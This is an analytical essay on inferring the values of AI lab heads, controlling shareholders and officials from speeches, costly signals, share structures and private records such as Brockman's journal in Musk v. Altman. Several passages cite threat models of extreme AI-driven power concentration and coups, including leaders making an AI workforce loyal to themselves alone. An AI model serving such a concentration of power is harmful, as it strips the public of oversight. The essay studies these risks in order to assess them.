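# How to estimate the actual values of the people likely to control advanced AI

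## Whose values are in question, and what it means to estimate them

Advanced artificial intelligence costs so much to build that only a few companies build the most capable systems. The people who run those companies, those who hold the votes in them and the government officials with authority over them will make many of the decisions about what the systems do and for whom. Law, competition and money limit their choices, but within those limits much depends on what they value. Voters, legislators and employees choosing a lab all act on some guess about those values.

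A person's *values* are what they would bring about, and what they would give up for it, when free to choose. Observers can't see values directly and have only evidence such as speeches, leaked messages, share registers, donations and resignations. Each of these also has other causes, such as a lawyer's advice, a rival's launch date or the wish to look good. Estimating someone's values means inferring them from this evidence, then predicting what the person would do with more power than they have now.

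### The likely controllers

The *likely controllers* are the company heads, investors and officials with a realistic chance of directing the most capable AI systems. The most visible of them run the *frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable models. In the United States, as of late 2026, the heads of these labs are Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind (who answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai), Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI. Their counterparts in China run companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. A lab head decides which models the company trains, how long it tests them before release, and who may use them for what purposes.

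The people with voting control of a lab or a large stake in it, who are often the same people, decide who runs it and how much money it has to spend. Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company Alphabet, hold founders' shares with extra votes. Anthropic's arrangement, public since its stock market filing of October 2026, is more unusual. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a single share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, but no claim on the company's profits. The seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. Another single share, which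 elects a majority of the board, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with four trustees at present and one empty seat. Amazon and Google own stock that has no votes except where the law requires them. A large stake therefore doesn't always bring a say in decisions, either for them or for the investors who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

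Officials decide whether the state buys the technology, restricts it or, in an emergency, takes command of it. The most important are the president and the defence secretary in the United States, and the leadership of the Communist Party in China. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the power to restrict earlier in 2026, when he sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between the company and the Department of War a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power.

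Officials may well matter more than company heads. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast from the newsletter of the research group Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the 23% comes from scenarios involving a head of government. Scenarios involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, so a study of chief executives alone would miss most of the danger that nonplus describes. These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus says, but there is a good reason for the ordering: a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

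Boards and staff constrain all of these people to some degree. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that top researchers are so scarce that losing them could be fatal to a lab, and that they have used this leverage to oppose military contracts and demand protection for whistleblowers. The investor concedes that executives control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that people who resign in protest are replaced. Boards and staff can also work against each other. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse, and he was back within a week. Staff may lose their leverage if AI takes over their work, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.

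### Four things that go by the name of values

Arguments about whether some lab head has "good values" often go nowhere because the people arguing mean different things.

- Final goals: what the person would bring about for its own sake if nobody could stop them.
- Willingness to give up power for other goods, such as safety or a wider sharing of the benefits, when they cannot have both.
- Respect for rules and for other people's consent: whether the person keeps to limits, and asks those affected, even when convinced of knowing better.
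- Quality of judgement: how well the person updates on evidence, resists convenient conclusions and foresees consequences.

A person's goals for humanity don't determine whether they will respect limits on their power. Someone might sincerely want to end poverty and intend to do it without asking anyone's permission, while someone with no large plans for humanity might hand over authority on the day their contract requires it.

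Judgement belongs on the list, though it is not strictly a value, because observers so often mistake a difference in belief for a difference in what people care about. Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, collected widely differing statements that lab leaders made in early 2025. Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, while Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Someone who agreed with Pichai might release models quickly out of concern for everyone who would otherwise go without. Someone who accepted Musk's estimate would need another reason to release them as quickly. Amodei has offered one, arguing that building too fast risks losing control of the technology, but that authoritarian countries could win if the democracies build too slowly. A fast release schedule by itself therefore fits at least three sets of beliefs,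 all of them compatible with caring a great deal about other people.

### Final goals or the willingness to give up power

A commenter on an internet forum about AI risk has argued that outsiders pay too much attention to final goals. At almost every point in a race to build advanced AI, and above all near its end, a leader can gain expected power by giving up something else, such as a safety test, an outside check, or a promise to share the benefits. The commenter reasons that how readily leaders make this trade predicts their conduct, whatever they mean to do with the power afterwards, and that final goals matter mainly once somebody has won and has no competitors left.

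Leaders sympathetic to safety often support it in ways that don't require giving up power, such as funding good safety research. Those acts are welcome, but they don't show how these leaders would choose when safety and power conflict, which is what an observer wants to know.

As advice on where to look first this seems right. Most of the decisions that lab heads face in the next few years are trades of this kind, and the record already contains plenty of them. The clean break between the race and its aftermath is harder to defend. Suppose that one lab head in five takes every such trade, and that doing so doubles their chance of winning. Then one winner in three will be a person of that sort, because the race has selected for them. The winner also inherits whatever boards, rivals and laws have survived the race. A leader who spent it removing checks will meet fewer of them afterwards, so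 habits from the race help to settle both who wins and how freely the winner's final goals can operate. (Those goals may also shift, since holding power can itself change what a person wants.)

A leader's final goals also affect how hard they compete for power. A leader who expects a rival to do terrible things with the technology has a reason to grab power that has nothing to do with enjoying it. To an outside observer, fear of a rival and desire for power can look the same for years. A lab with its own chips, money and customers also has to choose between restraint and staying competitive less often than one that must keep raising funds, so a record of restraint may reflect the lab's finances more than its leader's values. The willingness to give up power is still worth estimating, but a count of power-seeking moves is a poor measure of it unless the observer also asks what the leader believed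 and what alternatives they had.

### Turning the question into odds

Estimating a person's values means giving a probability that they would do a specified thing in a specified situation. For example, one could estimate how likely an AI company's leader would be to delay a release by at least three months if her own safety team reported that the finished model had failed a test for dangerous behaviour, and a rival planned to launch within six weeks. Later events could show whether she would, but they couldn't confirm or refute an answer to "Does she have good values?"

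Each of the four senses yields questions of this form. For final goals, would this person let others decide how to divide the gains if no rivals were left? For rules and consent, would they comply with a court ruling against them that nobody could enforce? For judgement, would they revise a public forecast of their own within a year of being shown strong evidence against it? Someone likely to do one of these things may be unlikely to do another. A probability of 30% on one question is a forecast about one kind of conduct, not a verdict on the person's character, and a different situation needs a separate forecast.

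A forecast of this sort starts from a *base rate*, which is how common a trait is in the group a person belongs to, before the observer knows anything about the individual. The choice of group is awkward here. Heads of large companies, founders and heads of state would probably each supply a different figure, and none of them has ever held the kind of power in question. Evidence about the individual then moves the estimate by its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins the two, most simply in terms of odds:

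posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that one lab head in five would delay the release, and that some act in the record is three times as probable from a lab head who would delay as from one who would not:

posterior odds = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4  
probability = 3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43%

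The numbers are invented, but the result is typical. People who would delay are three times as likely to do what this person did, but it is still more likely than not that this person wouldn't delay. The same rule applies to the earlier example, where lab heads who take every trade are twice as likely to win as the others. Knowing that a lab head won raises the probability that they take every trade from one in five to one in three.

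### Cheap talk and costly signals

Evidence that people with opposite values would produce equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however moving it sounds. The standard example is *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so people with opposite aims could equally make it. In November 2026 Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, agreed that humans should retain authority over society's future, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future*. A leader who planned to hold that authority personally could truthfully agree too. Their disagreement over whether humans could surrender the authority or lose the ability to exercise it is more informative, though mostly about their beliefs rather than their values.

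Signing a commitment can be nearly as weak as a speech as evidence of a leader's values. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Görgen (2026), in a critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that each company's own board would be in charge of its audits, and that no public body would see the results or could punish a breach. Suppose 95% of leaders who would keep such a commitment under pressure would sign it, and 90% of those who would not keep it would also sign. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a signature raises a 20% estimate that a leader would keep the commitment to 21%. A refusal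 has a ratio of one half and would lower the estimate to 11%, though the direction could reverse if some leaders would have refused because they found the text too weak. Since all six companies signed, observers learned almost nothing about how they differ.

A *costly signal* is an act that people without the value in question would be less likely to do, because it means giving up something they would want to keep. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Based on the shareholdings that Lichtenberg reports, the seven together own about a tenth of the company. After the gifts they would own about 2% and still control 50.1% of the votes, because their controlling share does not depend on how much stock they hold. The pledge is therefore some evidence about how much they want money, and will be better evidence once they have made the gifts. It is almost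 no evidence about their willingness to give up power, since they give up none by making it. The trust's right to elect most of the board is more direct evidence about that, but how much it shows depends on whether the trustees could really overrule the founders.

Release dates test the values of every lab's head. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, told Pillay that AI teams have repeatedly had to cut corners and skip steps to launch before a competitor. A lab head who delays a launch to run a safety test risks losing customers and investors, which in a race comes close to losing power. Someone indifferent to safety would have little reason to take that risk. But if the lab has a comfortable lead, waiting a month is weak evidence that the same person would wait when behind.

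## Public statements

Company heads and officials speak in public constantly, so their statements are the most plentiful evidence of what they value, but they are also the easiest to fake. Political scientists faced the same problem during the Cold War with leaders they could not interview. They developed *assessment at a distance*, which means measuring a leader's beliefs or traits from their words and record.

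### Turning speeches into scores

An analyst first collects a leader's speeches and interviews, usually tens of thousands of words. Software then tags certain verbs and qualifying words and counts how many fall into each category. Finally, the analyst compares the scores with the averages for a reference group of leaders, because a score means little without a baseline.

*Operational code analysis* infers a leader's beliefs mainly from the verbs they use. It began with research on how the Bolsheviks thought about politics, and according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the political scientist Alexander George saw that it could be useful for studying other leaders too. George set out ten questions about a leader's beliefs, and Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and others later found ways to answer them by counting. Analysts classify each verb by whether the speaker's own side or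 somebody else is acting, and by whether the action is hostile (a punishment, a threat, words of opposition) or cooperative (an appeal, a promise, a reward).

To score how friendly a leader thinks the world is, the analyst takes the verbs about other people's actions and subtracts the hostile share from the cooperative share. In recordings of his private meetings, the Iraqi president Saddam Hussein scored 0.11. The average for 110 world leaders was 0.34, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.19:

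(0.11 − 0.34) / 0.19 ≈ −1.2

Saddam saw the world as 1.2 standard deviations more hostile than the average leader did. The comparison with other leaders matters because even he described others as cooperating slightly more often than not.

Five of the ten scores describe the world as the leader sees it: how friendly it is, how likely the leader's aims are to succeed, how predictable events are, how much the leader controls, and how much depends on chance. The other five describe the leader's own conduct: whether it is broadly cooperative or hostile, how intense the tactics are, how much risk the leader accepts, how readily they switch between cooperation and conflict, and which tools they prefer, such as promises or threats. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) used scores from public speeches to study how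 Presidents George Bush and Bill Clinton handled conflicts abroad.

The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed *Leadership Trait Analysis*, which measures seven traits. She prefers interviews to speeches because speechwriters often write the speeches.

| Trait | What the analyst counts | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs for actions by the speaker or the speaker's state, as a share of all verbs | Sees the world as changeable and discounts obstacles |
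| Need for power | Verbs for gaining, keeping or restoring influence over others | Wants control over other people |
| Conceptual complexity | Words like "possibly" against words like "certainly" | Sees shades of grey and revisits decisions |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I" and "my" in which the speaker takes the lead or receives praise | Feels equal to events |
| Task focus | Words about getting work done against words about people's feelings and loyalty | Puts solving the problem above holding the group together |
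| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion | Expects bad motives |
| In-group bias | Mentions of the speaker's own group that praise it or stress its strength | Puts the group's standing first |

The need for power is the trait most relevant to whether a leader would give power up, but its score still measures only how the leader talks. A company head who describes a lawsuit, a hiring campaign and a takeover bid will use many of the verbs that raise the score, whatever they feel about power. Because the reference groups consist of politicians, an executive's scores would also partly reflect the difference between business and diplomacy.

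Analysts have scored several current heads of state. Kai He and Huiyun Feng profiled Xi Jinping in 2013, the year he became China's president, so their profile is now old. Dyson (2017) used Vladimir Putin's speeches and interviews to ask, among other things, whether he is a rogue leader. In *Profiling the President*, White applied both schemes to Donald Trump's foreign policy.

Trump is also difficult for the software to assess because it scores words at face value. In a thesis on populist leaders, Luengas found that operational code scores made Trump and Boris Johnson look much more cooperative than expected, though the expectation could also be wrong. The scores moved in the expected direction as the two men took office, so changes in a person's scores may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

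### Public words against private ones

Estimating leaders' values from their public statements assumes that those statements reveal their private beliefs. But leaders may practise *impression management*, choosing their words for the effect they want on an audience. Few leave enough records of what they said in private for anyone to check. Saddam Hussein did, because he taped his meetings, and US forces found the tapes after invading Iraq in 2003. He hadn't expected outsiders to hear them, and he spoke candidly about sensitive subjects.

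In 2014 two political scientists compared 58,000 words of this private talk with 330,000 words from Saddam's speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They measured how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own side's conduct was, how far he believed he could control events, and how complex his thinking was. They scored each measure for all topics together and for the United States, Iran and Israel separately, making 16 comparisons. In 13 of them, his public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders, and in 13 the two scores were within one standard deviation of each other. The main difference was that he showed more complex thinking in private and spoke more categorically in public.

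These figures are less reassuring than they look. Saddam was so much more hostile than the average leader that he could soften his public words a good deal and still come out as hostile. The same softening could move a leader near the average to the other side of it. The three widest gaps between his public and private statements also all concern the United States, the enemy with the most reason to want the truth. When the subject was America, his talk about Iraq's own actions was 4.5 standard deviations more hostile than the average leader's in private, but only 1.1 in public. The private sample on this topic was only about 7,000 words, so the estimate is rough. Still, if AI executives are anything like him, their public words may be a fair guide to how they see the world but a poor guide to what they intend towards their strongest rival.

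The two political scientists point out that leaders perform in private meetings too, and that Saddam may have been playing a part for his advisers. They also warn that a leader's worldview doesn't predict a particular act, since a leader can detest another state but leave it alone out of prudence.

Recordings exist for John F. Kennedy as well. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored his public and private words from 1962 and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis. Someone who had only the speeches could have missed that. Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private statements again in 2009, and later researchers cite the result as support for inferring private beliefs from public speech. The method therefore has encouraging results for only two politicians, both talking mostly about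 foreign enemies. Lawsuits have begun to reveal private writing by technology executives, such as the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which would allow a similar comparison.

### Scoring AI leaders' texts

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored by hand 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Pichai. Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that expressed or resisted an excessive trust in technology, counted the stronger kinds double, and subtracted the sceptical points from the enthusiastic ones per thousand words. Most texts leaned towards enthusiasm, and ten combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. But the scores varied too widely to be explained by a single "Silicon Valley" outlook.

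Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, delivered at a government summit on AI safety, were an outlier at the sceptical end. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, written to describe what could go right, is strongly utopian, though he doubts that technology brings progress by itself. His values are unlikely to have changed so much in a year, so topic and audience probably account for much of the difference.

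The scoring also assumes that proposing a technical fix for a danger shows enthusiasm, and gives it double weight. A lab head who spends a page on methods for controlling AI will therefore seem more enthusiastic than one who only asks for a law. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating the scores as objective measures of anyone's beliefs. The method also needs long essays, so it leaves out leaders who prefer podcasts and short posts. Hassabis and Musk are missing because neither had published a text that met the criteria.

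Language models could read far more material than one researcher. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), quoted in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), found that the best models place single tweets on a political scale as accurately as the average of several independent raters. Two studies from late 2026 used language models to code company reports, which lawyers and committees write, rather than executives' own speech. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had models label incidents and passages from US company filings and support each label with a quotation. It checked the main model against a human coder on 100 incidents and 100 passages.

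*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, shows that such coding can fail when the thing being searched for is rare. The study tested its system on 474 passages that a person had labelled. The system found 97% of the passages that discussed AI risks, and 82% of the passages it flagged as risks were correct. It also flagged 40 passages as describing harm from AI, and all 40 flags were wrong because the sample contained no such passage. Statements of willingness to give up power are similarly rare in executives' speeches, so anyone using a model to search for them would have to read every hit.

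### When talk carries information

Even perfect coding of public statements can't establish whether a speaker is sincere. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who faces no penalty for lying. They showed that the speaker can convey less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, and nothing once those interests are far enough apart.

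Suppose a lab knows how safe its new AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public considers every score equally likely. The lab always wants the public to react as if the AI were 5 points safer than it is. The public could not trust exact scores, because the lab would inflate them. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the lab can still credibly convey three grades, roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. The public therefore learns more precisely how safe the AI is when the news is bad. If the lab wanted a reaction 25 or more points too favorable, it could credibly convey nothing.

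The problem is worse with AI leaders, because the model assumes that listeners know how far the speaker's interests differ from their own, which is what observers are trying to find out. Most statements about final goals therefore carry little information. In April 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town. Lab heads are unlikely to publish the opposite, whatever their character.

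A public statement is better evidence of a leader's values if it goes against their interest, or if they made it before they had wealth or office to protect. It is also better evidence if they repeat it to audiences who dislike it, or if it is specific enough that others would notice if they acted against it.

### What AI leaders have said

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They also proposed two principles for all labs: limits on how far AI may exceed people would loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

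The sentence about superintelligence doesn't specify which people would hold that control, and neither did the agreement among lab leaders that November. Nobody could detect a breach until a lab had already built a system that people couldn't control. The two principles could become testable, but Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In a commentary with the same title as the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

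It is harder to judge whether the proposal goes against OpenAI's interest. A cap on capability would hurt a company whose investors are paying for increasingly capable models. But Altman and Brockman want the cap to apply to every lab, and a company near the front loses less when everyone stops than when it stops alone. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders could in principle check this claim because it describes an action.

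Altman and Brockman signed the text jointly, so it contains what both could accept and is a poor guide to the views of either. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that they agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Altman had been saying similar things all autumn. In early September he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he said later that month that safety rather than business pressure must set the pace. If one such statement had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, six independent ones would together have a ratio of about 3. But six versions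 of one company message have a common cause, so the other five add little evidence beyond the first.

Sam Altman's public statements on AI regulation would be stronger evidence of his values if he had kept to one position in front of people who disliked it. In May 2023 he urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, under an administration hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 he was backing independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but each position also suited the politics of the time. Dario Amodei took a less politically convenient position in June 2025, when he argued in the New York Times against the ten-year ban on state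 AI laws that the president's party was promoting. But the transparency rule he proposed instead would have required little change from Anthropic, since by his own account it already published that kind of information.

Older statements avoid part of this problem, because a person can't have invented a danger to advertise a lab he didn't yet run. Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, over a year before he helped found OpenAI. In February 2015, also before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was still a Google employee when he co-wrote a 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Musk and Altman were already rich when they made these statements, so only Amodei's paper predates both wealth and leadership of a lab.

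These early statements are good evidence of what the three men believed about AI, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up for those beliefs. Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without any safety report, according to a Fortune article cited in *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that stopping the development of human-level AI forever was neither possible nor desirable. This is consistent with his later preference for never building superintelligence over losing control of it, because that preference matters only if he concludes that control would fail. Beliefs can also change in office, so Renshon, in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (2008), measured George W. Bush's beliefs just before his presidency and in three later phases.

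Amodei came closer than most to speaking against his own interest in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, when he named AI companies themselves among those who might use the technology to seize power. A chief executive gains little from making regulators suspicious of the whole industry. On the other hand, Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, so a warning that costs its rivals goodwill may earn it some. Warnings of danger have this double use in general, because a product that could threaten civilisation must also be very powerful. (His essay of 30 November 2026 also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, but that is an act with a price.)

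Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country paused too. He may well mean it, but the condition is so unlikely to be met that someone with no interest in pausing could say the same.

Promises made jointly to governments are often too vague to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the pledges that companies began making in 2023 and found that only the one on public reporting gave the public a way to check what the companies had done. Zuckerberg made a more specific commitment in July 2024, when he argued that Meta should release its AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. He also said that year that openness suited Meta's business because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. A year later he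 wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as it approached superintelligence. His business argument had already given readers grounds to doubt that he valued openness enough to lose money for it.

Officials sometimes have to be more specific than executives, because subordinates must carry out what they say. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He ordered it to write terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. When Anthropic refused such terms, he sanctioned the company. The memo therefore predicted how he would treat a supplier's limits on military uses of AI, and most of the statements above are probably less predictive. It is much weaker evidence of how he would treat a limit set by a court or by Congress, because "lawful"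 does not specify who decides what the law allows.

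## Private records and testimony from colleagues

A diary has no audience, and a text to a friend or an email to a partner has a small one, so each can reveal things that people leave out of speeches to protect their image. People also write them as events happen, before they know which version will make them look good. In March 2025, senior US officials accidentally added a magazine editor to a group chat about air strikes in Yemen. Vice-President JD Vance wrote in the chat that he thought they were making a mistake, but offered to keep his concerns to himself. People outside the group learned that he disagreed only because the chat leaked.

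Private records can also mislead. Outsiders usually see them only because of a lawsuit or leak, so the available records cover a few people in great detail and most others not at all. In a lawsuit, each side's lawyers choose which extracts to present. People also use diaries to try out thoughts they may reject the next day. The trial of *Musk v. Altman* in April and May 2026 produced the richest private record yet of how a frontier lab's founders dealt with each other, and it has all these problems.

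### Brockman's journal and what Musk heard

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had assured him it would stay a nonprofit while secretly planning to turn it into a business. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents.

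In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the case should go to trial. Her ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes both the journal and the emails to Musk, so readers can compare them. The "b-corp" in the journal is a for-profit company that also has a public purpose.

| Date | What Musk heard | What Brockman wrote privately |
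|---|---|---|
| August or September 2017 | Proposals for a for-profit company | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Accepting Musk's terms "nukes" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" |
| From 21 September 2017 | Altman: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman, through an intermediary: he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure" | The judge quotes no entry |
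| 6 November 2017 | They wanted "more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there" | "we truly want the b-corp"; "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"; "the true answer is that we want him out" |
| Days later | The judge quotes no message | "it would be nice to be making the billions"; "maybe we should flip to a for profit" |
| January 2018 | OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit | The judge quotes no entry |

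Press accounts give different dates for when Brockman wrote the line about $1 billion. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, put it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Local News Matters put it in August 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gave the date as 21 August 2018, though the year is evidently a misprint. The judge dated it to September 2017.

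The line very probably came before the assurances. In the passage that the judge quotes with it, Brockman is weighing Musk's terms for a for-profit company. Those negotiations ended on 20 September, when Musk emailed that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", and the assurances were replies to that email. The November entry about "making the billions" did come days after an assurance, so Atkins may have confused the two. The order matters because Brockman may have changed his mind between asking how to get rich and promising to keep a nonprofit. If he had made the promise first, the entry would look more like evidence that he never meant it.

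### Did Brockman deceive Musk?

Musk's lawyers presented the entries of 6 November as a confession. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman never committed to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, "commit" that autumn meant accepting Musk's terms, which Brockman and Sutskever never did. Musk wanted them to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and agree not to poach staff.

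The longer extract that OpenAI published supports part of this. Brockman's remark that he couldn't claim to be committed comes before his notes on what Musk said at their meeting. He follows the remark with a draft of what to tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He later recorded telling Musk something close to that. He seems to have been looking for something to say that would not be a lie.

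But Brockman also wrote that if they went for-profit, Musk could "correctly" say that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting to do it without him. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and his staff that they preferred a b-corp. This may well be true, since Musk had been discussing one with them in September, but the journal suggests that they didn't tell him they wanted to exclude him. On the evidence available, Brockman probably avoided a direct lie in November but hid something he knew Musk would want to know.

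The judge ruled only that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. At that stage of a case, a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting dismissal, here Musk, so her ruling is not a finding that Brockman deceived anyone.

The November entries also contain plans that Brockman rejected. He wrote that he wanted Musk out, and OpenAI admits that the others considered removing Musk from the board, but they didn't. Brockman testified that removing Musk had felt right for the mission but wrong personally (Lopatto, 2026). In the same entry, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's lawyers used this note to argue that Brockman knew he was doing wrong, but he wrote it more than a year before OpenAI created a for-profit company, when he could still decide against it. Someone planning a betrayal might write such a sentence, but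 it seems more likely to come from someone with a conscience.

Altman's messages to Musk about the company OpenAI created in 2019 raise a similar question about his candour. He sent Musk the proposed terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, so he did not hide the company's existence. The draft said that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, but the cap was above $250 billion. The judge noted that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk the details of the cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the new company. Musk did not reply to either document, although he did ask Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

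### How extracts change the meaning

Both sides quoted selectively. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of the call, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". In the full sentence, he is planning a for-profit company. The judge's order nevertheless repeats the shortened phrase, including the verb "insisted", in its account of undisputed facts. OpenAI published its correction a day after The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reported the order.

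OpenAI's post in turn leaves out the line about $1 billion, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Reporters can also introduce errors. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, combined the wish to be "making the billions" and the prediction of "a very nasty fight" in a single sentence, although the order shows that Brockman wrote them days apart. Anyone using such a record should find the longest version available and check what comes just before and after the famous line.

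Emails need even more care than diaries, because the writer wants to influence the reader. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they were "happy to give up on the equity, personal control". At about the same time, Brockman wrote in his diary that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked what would make him a billionaire. The emails alone would have made him seem unusually indifferent to money.

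Lawsuits also expose some leaders far more than others. No court has published a journal by Amodei or Hassabis, if either keeps one, and almost nothing comparable exists for the heads of Chinese labs. We therefore can't conclude from Brockman's journal that he cares more about money than executives whose diaries have stayed private. Hassabis appears in the exhibits mostly as the rival whom everyone feared. In one email, a Musk employee passes on a rumour about his relations with his staff, which she had heard from Altman and another friend. A rumour that comes through a competitor is very weak evidence. Comparisons between leaders will probably get harder, since any executive who followed the trial has a reason to write less down.

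### How much the money mattered

Brockman's testimony is better evidence of his motives than the journal alone, because it was against his interests. In his deposition, given under oath before trial, he accepted that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). He also admitted that he had never given OpenAI the $100,000 he had said he would donate when asking others for money.

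Brockman testified at the trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman, who had once hoped for $1 billion, had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Sherwood News reported that Brockman hesitated, then said he had asked Altman how to donate and Altman had promised to get back to him.

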